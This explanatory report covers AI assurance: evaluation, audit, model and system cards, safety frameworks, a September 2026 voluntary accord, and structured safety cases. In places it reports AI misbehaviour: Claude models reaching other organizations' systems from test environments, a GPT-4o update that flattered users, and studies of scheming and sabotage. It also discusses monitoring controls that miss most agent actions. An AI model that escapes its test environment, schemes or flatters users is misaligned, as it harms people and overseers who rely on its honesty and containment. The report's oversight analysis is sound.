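# Assurance for Complex AI Systems: Testing, Documentation, Audit and Remedy

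## What assurance means and why complex AI systems are hard to assure

AI assurance is the practice of giving people justified confidence in what a company or public body says about an AI system, based on evidence that others can check. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) notes that the word comes from accountancy, and it later spread to cyber security and quality management. A developer may be right about its product and still give no assurance if nobody outside the company can check its evidence.

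### Claim, evidence and argument

Suppose a city runs an AI assistant that tells residents whether they qualify for a heating subsidy, and the city says the assistant is right at least 95 times in 100. This statement is a claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. To support the claim, city staff give the assistant 1,000 questions from last winter's files and count 960 correct answers. The count is the evidence. The argument is the reasoning from that evidence to how well the assistant will answer residents next winter. It depends on the assumptions that the new questions will resemble the old ones, that the staff who marked the answers know the rules, and that the assistant on the city's website is the one they tested. Any of these assumptions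 could be false even if the count of 960 is correct.

Assurance requires a claim, evidence, and a link between them. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) write in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that confidence in a claim has no basis without evidence, and that data collected without a claim satisfies a procedure but informs no decision. They worry most about cases where claim and evidence are both present but nobody has examined the link between them, which look like assurance from the outside.

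More testing cannot make up for a weak step in an assurance argument. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) uses subjective logic, which is related to probability theory but separates uncertainty from disbelief. With *r* observations for a statement, *s* against it and a constant *W* (usually 2), belief is *r*/(*r*+*s*+*W*), disbelief is *s*/(*r*+*s*+*W*) and uncertainty is *W*/(*r*+*s*+*W*). The city's 960 right and 40 wrong answers give a belief of 0.958 that the assistant will answer a question of that kind correctly, a disbelief of 0.040 and an uncertainty of 0.002. Ten test questions would have left an uncertainty of 0.17. But the method also requires a separate opinion on each step of the argument, including how far success with old questions implies success with new ones. If the city has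 no idea about that, testing another 10,000 old questions will not make it more certain that the assistant can answer new ones.

### Who checks, and what the check is for

Evaluation, audit and certification meet different needs, though people often treat them as the same thing, and none of them remedies harm.

| Activity | What happens | In the city's case |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Someone runs tests that measure what a system can do or tends to do | Staff put 1,000 old questions to the assistant |
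| Audit | An assessor examines a system or organization against stated claims or criteria and reports a conclusion | An outside firm checks the marking, the records and which version the staff tested |
| Certification | A recognized body attests that a product or process meets a published standard | A certifier confirms that the vendor's management of its AI meets an international standard |
| Remedy | Someone explains, reverses, repairs or compensates | A resident wrongly told "no" gets the subsidy, and the vendor fixes the fault |

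A conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets requirements set by law or a standard before anyone sells or uses it, can end in certification. None of these checks determines whether to switch the system on. Richard and colleagues separate that decision from testing because it also depends on need, cost and schedule and usually belongs to someone outside the test team.

Writers use "audit" differently. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), an audit examines outcomes, mostly after deployment, and tends to be punitive, while assurance also covers how people built the system and aims to improve it along the way. Other writers call both kinds of work auditing. The table uses "audit" in a broad sense that includes both.

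Who does the checking also matters. The vendor's tests of its own assistant are a first-party assessment. The city's tests are a second-party assessment, because the city did not build the assistant but bought it and has an interest in it working. A third party neither built the system nor uses it. The UK government describes this as independence from the product and "no user interest" in it. Kim and colleagues require only that assessors come from outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would allow assessors from other teams at the same company. The stricter definition seems better, because a third party is meant to avoid conflicts of interest.

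Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) point out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* that outside auditors often see only a system's outputs, while a company's own auditors can reach the training data and the intermediate versions. But companies rarely tell outsiders what their internal audits found, which Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) cite in *Can AI be Auditable?* as part of the reason the public doubts those audits.

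### Model, system and organization

A model is the trained network that turns an input into an output. A system is the product built around the model, including its instructions, filters, databases, tools and screen. In the UK government's example, GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a system that uses it. The organization behind both decides who gets access, which faults to fix and when to release.

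A statement that is true of the model may not hold for the rest of the system. The vendor's model may read subsidy rules well, but the assistant may still turn people away because its database holds last year's income limits. Or the website assistant may be fine while the vendor runs a second version on the city's phone line with the filters off. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use the term "abstraction error" for drawing a wrong conclusion about the whole from a correct finding about a part, and they describe four common forms.

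- An auditor examines the flagship product and misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or the routing between models, and the finding goes out of date although the model has not changed.
- Components that are safe alone become unsafe in combination, for instance when a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat gets tools and a long chain of tasks.
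- The public product is well guarded and the training servers are not, so that a thief can copy the model and run it without any of the product's safeguards.

Conversely, a model with a worrying tendency, such as a readiness to deceive users, may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls, so a bad result for the model does not necessarily mean that the system is unsafe.

*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing added a new subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 and argued to regulators that the subsystem's good record on a military tanker was sufficient evidence. That evidence may have been sound, but it came from a different aircraft, and the subsystem on the MAX-8 differed in important ways that pilots did not know about. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

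Developers do not always say which level they mean. Google DeepMind, for example, wrote a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use) on whether its model could scheme, that is, covertly pursue aims of its own. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that the safety case did not make clear whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or also its memory, tools and guardrails. It also reports that the safety case did not describe in any detail which teams inside the company would use the model, or for what. Even less information is available at the level of the organization, since audits of organizational safety are not common in AI, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

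### Why ordinary product testing falls short

Engineers who certify a train brake or an aircraft control system start from a specification. The same input gives the same output, the ways a part can fail are largely known, and once the design passes, the justification for certifying it holds until someone changes it. Lee and colleagues describe how AI systems differ on nearly all of these points.

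A language model's behavior is learned. Developers train the model to predict the next piece of text and find out afterwards what else it can do. No document lists what the model should do in each case for testers to check results against, and nobody can trace a given behavior to a given part the way an engineer traces a leak to a valve. The uses are also open-ended, since residents can type anything into the city's assistant. Richard and colleagues explain that testing never requires a list of every possible behavior, but it does require the range of behavior to have bounds, so that a sample can represent the whole. For many tasks, assessors also have no agreed right answer to test against, so they fall back on showing that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces.

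The system being tested also keeps changing. Aircraft software stays frozen after certification, but an AI product gets retrained, reconnected and given new tools. Often the changes come from a supplier. The city's vendor probably rents its model from another company, which may update it without notice, so neither the vendor nor the city can freeze the version the staff tested. Agents are systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools, and an agent that stores memories changes from one week to the next even if nobody modifies it.

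An agent that scores well on single steps can also fail often on long tasks. If it gets each step right 96 percent of the time, and its errors are independent and nobody catches them, it will complete 20 steps without error only 44 percent of the time. Real errors are seldom independent, since each output becomes the next input, so the true figure could be much higher or lower.

Harm also depends on the setting. *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) observes that a robot that spills water is a nuisance in a laboratory but more harmful in the home of someone who needs assistance. Kroll and colleagues cite a more serious case, a model that helped allocate extra care to high-risk patients in the United States. It used the cost of patients' past care to estimate how ill they were. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically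 underestimated their needs, even though its developers had been worrying about bias. Recognizing the fault required some knowledge of American health care.

Researchers disagree about how much of this problem is new. Richard and colleagues review 240 documented testing practices and conclude that established methods rest on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken. The assumptions fall into four groups: that testers can specify what the system will do, that it stays the same, that findings about the parts add up to a finding about the whole, and that a person can supervise it. The review covers agents in military command and excludes systems that answer a single prompt and keep no memory, so its conclusion does not fully apply to a system like the city's assistant. Kroll and colleagues reject the idea that AI is an alien technology that needs a new safety science. They argue that accidents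 can happen in any complex system even when every component works to specification, and that the lessons of Challenger and Three Mile Island apply directly. They class model-focused audits and documentation among "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals" when nobody shows how they lead to safer outcomes. Lee and colleagues partly agree. They say older safety engineering already dealt with probability, human operators and drift, but AI changes where and when uncertainty arises.

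Neither camp would accept a test of the model as proof that the deployed system is safe, so they differ less than they seem to on what to do next. One response is to claim less. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for AI in robots, says a claim should state the versions, tasks and operating conditions it covers, and the changes that call for a new check. The city could then replace "our assistant is accurate" with a claim that someone could check, such as "the March version of the assistant, using this year's rules, correctly answers at least 95 in 100 written questions in English about the heating subsidy, until the vendor changes the model or the council changes the rules".

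### From principles to mechanisms

Assurance came late to AI. In the second half of the 2010s, companies, governments and research bodies mostly wrote principles. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found that these documents converged on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, but differed on what those words meant and how to put them into practice.

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, counted at least 84 AI ethics initiatives and explained why they might change little. Their principles resembled those of medical ethics, but AI development lacked medicine's shared aim and legal duty to the patient, long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and sanctions such as the loss of a license. Research on professional codes supported this doubt. Codes had no discernible effect on unethical behavior unless organizations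 built them into their culture and enforced them.

Raji and colleagues, most of them at Google, responded in 2020 with a procedure for auditing a product internally before launch. It has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. Each stage produces documents, such as a social impact assessment or an analysis of how the product could fail, and the audit can end in a decision to drop the product. They illustrated the procedure with two invented clients, one wanting a smile detector for photo booths and the other a tool to screen for child abuse. An obvious weakness was that the auditors were employees who judged products against the company's own declared principles, which Mittelstadt had found too vague to guide anyone.

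A few months later, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, shifted the emphasis to checks by outsiders. They asked developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can support or undermine, and listed mechanisms that would help others check them. These included institutional mechanisms such as third-party audits and the sharing of incident reports, software mechanisms such as audit trails, and hardware mechanisms such as precise measurement of the computing power a project uses. They wrote that passengers trust aircraft because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around them, and little because of manufacturers' publicity. They also acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified, and that verification without public oversight would not make developers responsible.

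These works are now dated. They appeared before ChatGPT, when a typical audit examined a face-analysis program with a single task. Miles Brundage, who led the 2020 report, also led the 2026 proposal to audit whole AI companies.

### Four questions and five views

An outsider can ask four questions about any claim about an AI system: what the tests measured, what anyone recorded, who checked it, and what happens when the system fails. There are five views on where to put the most effort.

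The first view is that developers know their systems best and should therefore test them, document the results and publish what they find. A second view, which originated in aviation and nuclear engineering, is that test results mean little until a developer uses them to build a structured case for a stated use, which reviewers can then try to refute. Advocates of independent audit say that outsiders with deep access to non-public material must do the checking, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to grade the resulting confidence. Others want public authorities to set and enforce the standards so that companies do not choose their own. A final group starts with the person harmed, such as the resident who went without a subsidy, and asks whether she can get an explanation, a reversal or compensation without extraordinary effort.

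## The view that developers should test, document and disclose

Under the first of the five views, the company that builds the system does most of the work. Its staff test the product, write down what they did and found, publish what they safely can, and fix the faults. Everyone else judges the company by what it published and by whether it did what it promised.

The largest American AI companies hold some version of this view. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in 2023, accepts outside assessment but maintains that it complements rather than replaces a company's own safety work. President Donald Trump goes further, praising the companies' "tremendous self-policing" in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On the day of those remarks, September 29, 2026, he and leaders of six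 companies signed an accord on the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as worded in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). One signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, said after the meeting, however, that how to address the risks "is still under discussion".

### The case for relying on developers

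A company's own staff know things about a system that an outsider would need months to learn. They have the training data, the earlier versions, the failed experiments and the first customers' complaints. If the engineers behind the city's heating-subsidy assistant remember typing in the income limits by hand, they will check those first. Trump made the same point when he said it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

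Developers can also act fastest, because they control the training runs, the filters and the release date. According to NPR, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model on September 28, 2026, over safety concerns. An outside auditor with the same concerns would first have had to persuade the company to halt it.

Some details are dangerous to publish. For example, a full description of how a filter catches questions about nerve agents would help someone get past it. The Frontier Model Forum raises this problem for documents about safeguards, and adds that outsiders cannot repeat some tests unless the company exposes trade secrets or infrastructure it cannot safely share. A developer can instead run the full test in private and publish a summary.

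The Forum also argues that few outside organizations can yet do rigorous and secure assessments of the most capable models, and that the lack of technical standards makes different assessors' results hard to compare. Its members have an interest in this argument, since they are the companies that outsiders would assess. But if the shortage of assessors is real, much of the testing will not happen for now unless developers do it.

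Finally, publication lets outsiders hold a company to its commitments. If a developer announces that it will not release a model above a certain level of capability without specific safeguards, and then does so, employees, customers and journalists can show that it broke its word. In the United States the Federal Trade Commission can also pursue companies whose public statements deceive consumers, and several laws now require large developers to publish their safety policies. This argument depends on the promise being specific, because nobody can show that a company has broken a vague one, such as a promise to take safety seriously.

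### The documents

Developers and the organizations that buy from them keep seven main kinds of document.

| Document | What it should contain | Main readers |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why and how people collected a dataset, what and whom it covers, how they cleaned and labeled it, which uses suit it, who maintains it | Teams deciding whether to train a model on the data |
| Model card | The model's version, intended uses, test data and measures, results for different groups and conditions, known limits | Companies that build products on the model |
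| System card | The hazards that testers looked for in a product, their results, the safeguards, the reasons for release | Business customers, researchers, journalists, regulators |
| Risk report | An overall judgment of how likely a company's models are to cause a given serious harm, with the evidence for it | Company leaders and outside reviewers |
| Change log | The date and content of each change to the model, instructions, filters or tools, and the tests that staff repeated | Customers who need to know whether old results still hold |
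| Component inventory | The name, supplier and version of each model, dataset and software package, and what depends on what | Security teams and buyers |
| Internal AI record | Every AI system that an organization builds or uses, with its technical documents, data records and risk assessments | Managers and auditors |

Datasheets come from electronics, where even cheap components come with a sheet describing their properties and recommended use. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2021) proposed the same for training data. They advised against automating the process, because answering a datasheet's questions is meant to make the people who build a dataset think about their choices. A datasheet can reveal a fault without preventing it. One for the American health-care model described earlier would have recorded the use of past costs, but readers would still have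 had to recognise why that was a problem.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues introduced the model card, originally a page or two about one trained model, in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They mainly called on developers to break down test results by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and sex. An overall average can hide poor results for a smaller group. Suppose 900 of the city's 1,000 test questions come from homeowners and 100 from lodgers, and the assistant answers 98 percent of the homeowners' questions correctly but only 68 percent of the lodgers'. That makes 882 plus 68 correct answers, or 95 percent overall. The city could truthfully publish that figure even though the assistant got almost a third of the lodgers' questions wrong.

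System cards cover the product that people actually use. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) showed answers from an early version of the model beside answers from the launched version, so that readers could see some of what the safety training had changed. System cards have since grown a lot, and Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was more than 100 pages long, which suits researchers but not a council officer choosing an assistant. One developer's "model card" may also cover what another puts in a "system card", so a buyer has to check the contents.

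A system card usually accompanies one release, while a risk report starts from a threat and can cover several models, including any that only the company's staff use. In its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic asked whether its models might, on their own initiative, take harmful actions that would contribute to a later catastrophe. It judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible" and gave its reasons. Readers can dispute such a judgment more easily than 100 pages of separate test scores.

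The need for change logs became clear in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said that its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, though some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. It had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it promised to announce even subtle updates in future. The model behind the city's assistant can also change without notice.

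Component inventories grew out of software security. In 2021 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration listed seven basic fields for a "software bill of materials", including the supplier, the version and the other components the software depends on. Late that year researchers found a serious flaw in Log4j, a small logging program used in a vast number of products, and many companies struggled to find out whether they were running it. Inventories for AI add models and datasets to the list. They would let the city see at once whether a fault reported in a model affects its own assistant. But when a vendor rents access to another company's model over the internet, the inventory can only be as precise as the information that company chooses to reveal.

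The internal record has a more basic purpose, which is to show what AI an organization has. The UK government's *AI Management Essentials tool (accessible)*, a self-assessment questionnaire updated in February 2026, starts with this record. An organization states whether it keeps a record of the AI systems it develops and uses, what share of them the record covers, whether it has a process for adding new ones, whether it asks suppliers for their documents, and how often it reviews the record. Later questions cover where training data came from, who deals with reported failures, and whether the organization has set conditions under which it would stop using a system. The tool suggests answering complaints within 72 hours as a rule of thumb.

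Many buyers would be embarrassed by their answers to some of these questions. One is whether an organization that buys a ready-trained system has records of the full extent of the system's training data. The city almost certainly does not, and its vendor probably does not either. The questionnaire is useful for finding such gaps, but it provides weak assurance because most answers are a choice between "yes" and "no", or between "all", "some" and "none", and an organization completes it without showing anyone its records. Someone who wants to know what a system did in a particular case also needs an event log, because a list of systems doesn't include that information.

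### How a safety framework works

Documents describe a system but do not commit a company to anything. For the most capable models, developers also publish a safety framework, a policy that links levels of dangerous capability to tests and required safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes a typical framework in which internal teams first assess what the model can do and then, if it crosses a threshold, assess whether the safeguards are good enough. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* divides the process into five steps.

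OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It closely tracks a capability if the capability could plausibly lead to such harm, testers can measure it, and the harm would be new and either sudden or irreversible. Three areas met these conditions in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

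Each area has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give, in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if, for example, it would enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

Staff then test the model, starting with automated tests that they can run often. When the scores suggest that the model may be near a threshold, specialists follow up with slower work. A good test focuses on the steps where a would-be attacker usually gets stuck. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a "bottleneck assessment" and gives the example of questions about laboratory procedures that experts consider necessary for making a biological weapon. No score translates directly into "meaningful help", so staff have to judge what the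 scores mean. A model might beat specialists on written questions and still be of little use to a novice in the laboratory.

If the model has reached High, the company needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it releases the model. These safeguards, which staff also test, can include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, scanning conversations for such requests, banning accounts, limiting some abilities to vetted users, and protecting the model's files from theft. If a model has reached Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, because the model could do harm before anyone outside the company had used it.

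The last step is deciding whether to release the model. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on the safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

This can work in the public's favor. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it did not have definitive evidence that the product could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it treated the product as High anyway and turned on the matching safeguards. The framework also lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI announces the change and judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully. This is somewhat reasonable, since one company's restraint achieves less when competitors sell the same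 ability, but it makes OpenAI's promise depend partly on how its least careful competitor behaves.

Frameworks of this kind don't cover most of what goes wrong with ordinary AI products. Losing a heating subsidy because of a wrong answer falls far short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so a resident harmed this way has to rely on the more basic documents in the table.

### The September 2026 accord

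The accord brought the developers' view into national policy, at least in outline. It followed a run of embarrassing incidents. Those listed in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) include four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got into other organizations' systems from test environments, and testing incidents that Meta and OpenAI disclosed.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, was reportedly the main author. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) recounts that the idea came from a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner, and that Zuckerberg circulated a draft before the executives met Trump for lunch. The six signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of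 Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign.

Press reports give the text two titles, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The second reflects Trump's order, signed the same day, that federal agencies use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and does not imply that the accord covers only machines cleverer than people. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models makes four commitments:

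1. It will run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) during training and deployment. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. It will give an internal team the power to check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
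3. It will engage an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
4. It will have an independent committee of its board receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The arrangement resembles the way a listed company oversees its accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and an audit committee of the board. The law requires most of this for accounts, and a public body oversees the auditors, but the AI accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories agreed to meet regularly to work out standards and acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations" over time. NPR noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had previously promised them.

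The original text had no dates. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that on October 4 Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. Its members met the six companies on December 3 and agreed on a timetable. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. The commitment on boards is softer, as each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

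These deadlines are for starting the work, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing it. A company could hire a firm on December 30 and keep every auditor-related promise in the timetable before the firm had examined anything.

More importantly, the four commitments do not define "independent", set out what the auditor may see, or require a company to publish the auditor's report, which goes to the board committee. The accord is built on the idea that the public can trust companies to police themselves, but it gives the public very little to read. The auditor's task is also narrow, because it is only to find out whether the controls are "operating as intended", meaning as the company intended. Financial auditors distinguish between a control that is badly designed and one that is well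 designed but does not work in practice. If a developer's monitoring system reviews one percent of its agents' actions, as planned, an auditor could report that the control operates as intended even though it would miss nearly every break-in.

### Marking their own work

The main objection to this view is that the company chooses which threats count, sets the thresholds, designs the tests, interprets the scores and decides whether to release a product from which it hopes to earn billions. The result can be too favorable even if nobody lies. If staff can reasonably read a borderline score in two ways a month before launch, the company has strong reasons to prefer the reading that supports release.

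Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told NPR that it was a mistake to put "so much faith in self-policing", citing the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported a September 2026 poll in which 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

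The incidents are evidence for both sides. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed damaging facts about their own models. But their controls had failed to stop the models, and outsiders cannot count the incidents that a company missed or kept quiet. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the report is right, people inside OpenAI had the knowledge that the developers' view relies on, but the company did not act on it.

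Defenders of the view reply that outside checks depend on internal ones. An auditor who arrives at a company with no test records, version history or written thresholds has little to audit, and would first have to produce what the company should have produced. The Frontier Model Forum lends this reply some support by describing "confirmatory" assessments, in which an outsider examines the developer's own work. The outsider may rerun the tests, review whether they measure what they are supposed to, or trace the reasoning from the results to the decision to release.

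All of these depend on good records. To rerun a test, an assessor needs the exact prompts, the scoring rules, and a version of the model nearly identical to the one staff tested. Even a setting such as temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's answers, can change the result. The Forum reports that reruns often reveal subtle but important problems, such as errors in how staff ran the original test or a model that reacts strongly to small changes in wording. The documents are therefore useful even to someone who distrusts the company that wrote them, because they make its mistakes easier to find.

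This is a good reason to demand thorough internal work, but it does not answer the objection, because someone independent still has to check the system. Under the Forum's approach, developers bring in outside assessors "where appropriate", at the times and depths they consider most useful, so they decide how much outside scrutiny they get. The Forum acknowledges that a reviewer of documents may find a lack of evidence of danger treated as evidence of safety, results chosen because they support the conclusion, circular arguments, and underestimates of what attackers can do with simple tricks. It also concedes that documents describe safeguards as designed, which may differ from the safeguards in operation. An auditor of the city's assistant should therefore read the vendor's test records and then put a few hundred of the questions to the live website.

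## The view that safety must be argued in a structured case

An auditor of the city's assistant would have to decide what the vendor's test records show, even if the records were perfect. Safety engineers think assurance often goes wrong at this point. In their view, test results and documents prove nothing about safety until someone explains in a safety case why they support a particular claim. The developer usually writes the safety case, so this view also relies heavily on the developer. But the developer has to commit to particular steps of reasoning, which a reviewer can check for flaws.

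### From nuclear plants to language models

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), eight years after a reactor fire at Windscale. Other industries followed after their own disasters, including the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough factory and the 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which Hawkins (2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*) counts among the method's origins. Makers of trains, cars, aircraft and medical devices now write safety cases too.

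The idea of a "structured" case, with an explicit argument for how a system's design, checks and tests combine to make it safe, dates from the 1970s. In the 1990s engineers began to divide the argument itself into claims, each supported by evidence (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020, *Assurance 2.0*). This approach suits regulators who set a goal and leave companies to show how they will meet it, instead of prescribing each valve and alarm. It may also suit AI, since nobody yet knows what a detailed rule book for language models should contain.

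Interest in safety cases for frontier AI grew rapidly in 2024. Clymer et al. and Buhl et al. each published an influential proposal, and the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research priority. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

### Writing the argument down

Most safety cases build on a model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin described in the 1950s. Toulmin separated the data from the claim and asked for a "warrant", the reason for thinking that the data support the claim. The model also includes rebuttals, which are circumstances in which the claim would be false.

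Engineers mostly draw these arguments as trees, in one of two notations similar enough that someone who can read one can soon read the other. Claims, Argument, Evidence (CAE) puts the main claim at the top, the evidence at the bottom, and between them the arguments that connect each claim to what lies below it. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) uses "goal" for a claim, "strategy" for an argument and "solution" for a piece of evidence, and it has separate symbols for context and assumptions.

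Hawkins illustrates GSN with an insulin pump, following a six-step method by Tim Kelly. The first step is to state the claim, "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use", and the second is to define its terms. A design document identifies the pump, the user's guide defines routine use, and "adequately safe" means that every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable. The third step is to choose a strategy, here to address each known hazard in turn. The fourth is to state what the strategy relies on, which is a log listing three hazards: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. The fifth is to write a claim about each hazard, then repeat the process for each new claim until evidence can support it directly. The sixth is to cite that evidence.

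A structured safety case is only as complete as its hazard log, because the diagram of the argument does not show whether a hazard has been overlooked.

### Assurance 2.0 and its defeaters

Bloomfield and Rushby designed Assurance 2.0, a stricter version of CAE, partly to deal with this problem. In many safety cases, the lower claims only make the higher claim likely. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive wherever possible, so that if the lower claims are true, the higher one must be true. This usually requires adding a "side claim". For the pump, it would be that the log contains every credible hazard. The side claim makes a previously unstated assumption explicit, and it needs its own evidence.

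The method also separates what a piece of evidence is from what it means. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a software test that exercised the code thoroughly and found no faults. That is a measured result, and the case's author has to justify the step from it to the further claim that the program contains no unreachable code.

To judge how much the evidence is worth, Bloomfield and Rushby ask whether it would look different if the claim were false. One measure they recommend considering comes from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim. If P(e|c) is the probability of seeing evidence *e* when claim *c* is true, and P(e|¬c) the probability of seeing it when *c* is false, the weight of the evidence is

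(P(e|c) − P(e|¬c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|¬c)).

The result is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for evidence that is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and negative for evidence against the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against putting numbers into the formula, because the probabilities are guesses, but they think the question behind it is worth asking every time.

The next step is to search for defeaters, which are doubts that, if true, would break a step of the case. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) describes how to handle them. A reviewer can attach a doubt to any part of the tree, even one as vague as "I think there's something missing here". That part and everything above it, including the top claim, then count as unsupported, and someone has to investigate. If the doubt is right, the authors change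 the argument or the system, or explicitly accept a small remaining risk. If it is wrong, they write down why. Either way, the doubt can stay on file so that the next reviewer doesn't have to start again.

### A payment agent, argued in full

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads invoices and sends payment instructions to a gateway, a separate, much simpler program that is supposed to be the only route to the company's money. The company claims that version 4.1 of the agent, as used by the accounts department, never pays out more than $10,000 without human approval.

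The terms need definitions first. "Pays out" covers any transfer that the agent starts, and several transfers for one invoice count as a single payment, so the agent cannot get around the limit by splitting a $15,000 payment in two. "Human approval" means that a finance officer has checked the payee and amount against the invoice and accepted both before the money leaves.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports it |
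|---|---|---|
| 1. Every payment the agent starts goes through the gateway | A list of the agent's permissions; 50 attempts to reach the bank directly, all blocked | The agent cannot use a route for which it has no permission |
| 2. The gateway holds every payment over $10,000 until it receives an approval | A review of the gateway's code; 2,000 test payments, including split invoices and amounts one cent above and below the limit | The rule is short enough to read in full, and the tests cover the places where such rules usually fail |
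| 3. Every approval comes from a finance officer who has checked the payment | Sign-in records showing that officers use physical security keys; three months of approval logs | The agent has no key, so a person must have approved |
| 4. The agent and gateway in use are the versions that staff tested | Digital fingerprints of the installed files, compared with those in the test report | A changed file has a different fingerprint |

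The case also explicitly assumes that officers do not lend each other their keys and that the gateway converts foreign currencies correctly. If these assumptions and the four sub-claims are true, the top claim follows. The case looks quite good, and much better than a bare report of 2,000 passed tests, which could not establish that something never happens, however many payments the staff added.

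*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters into three kinds by what they attack, and the payment agent has one of each. A "rebutting" defeater gives a reason why a claim is false, an "undercutting" defeater exposes a flaw in the reasoning, and an "undermining" defeater casts doubt on the evidence.

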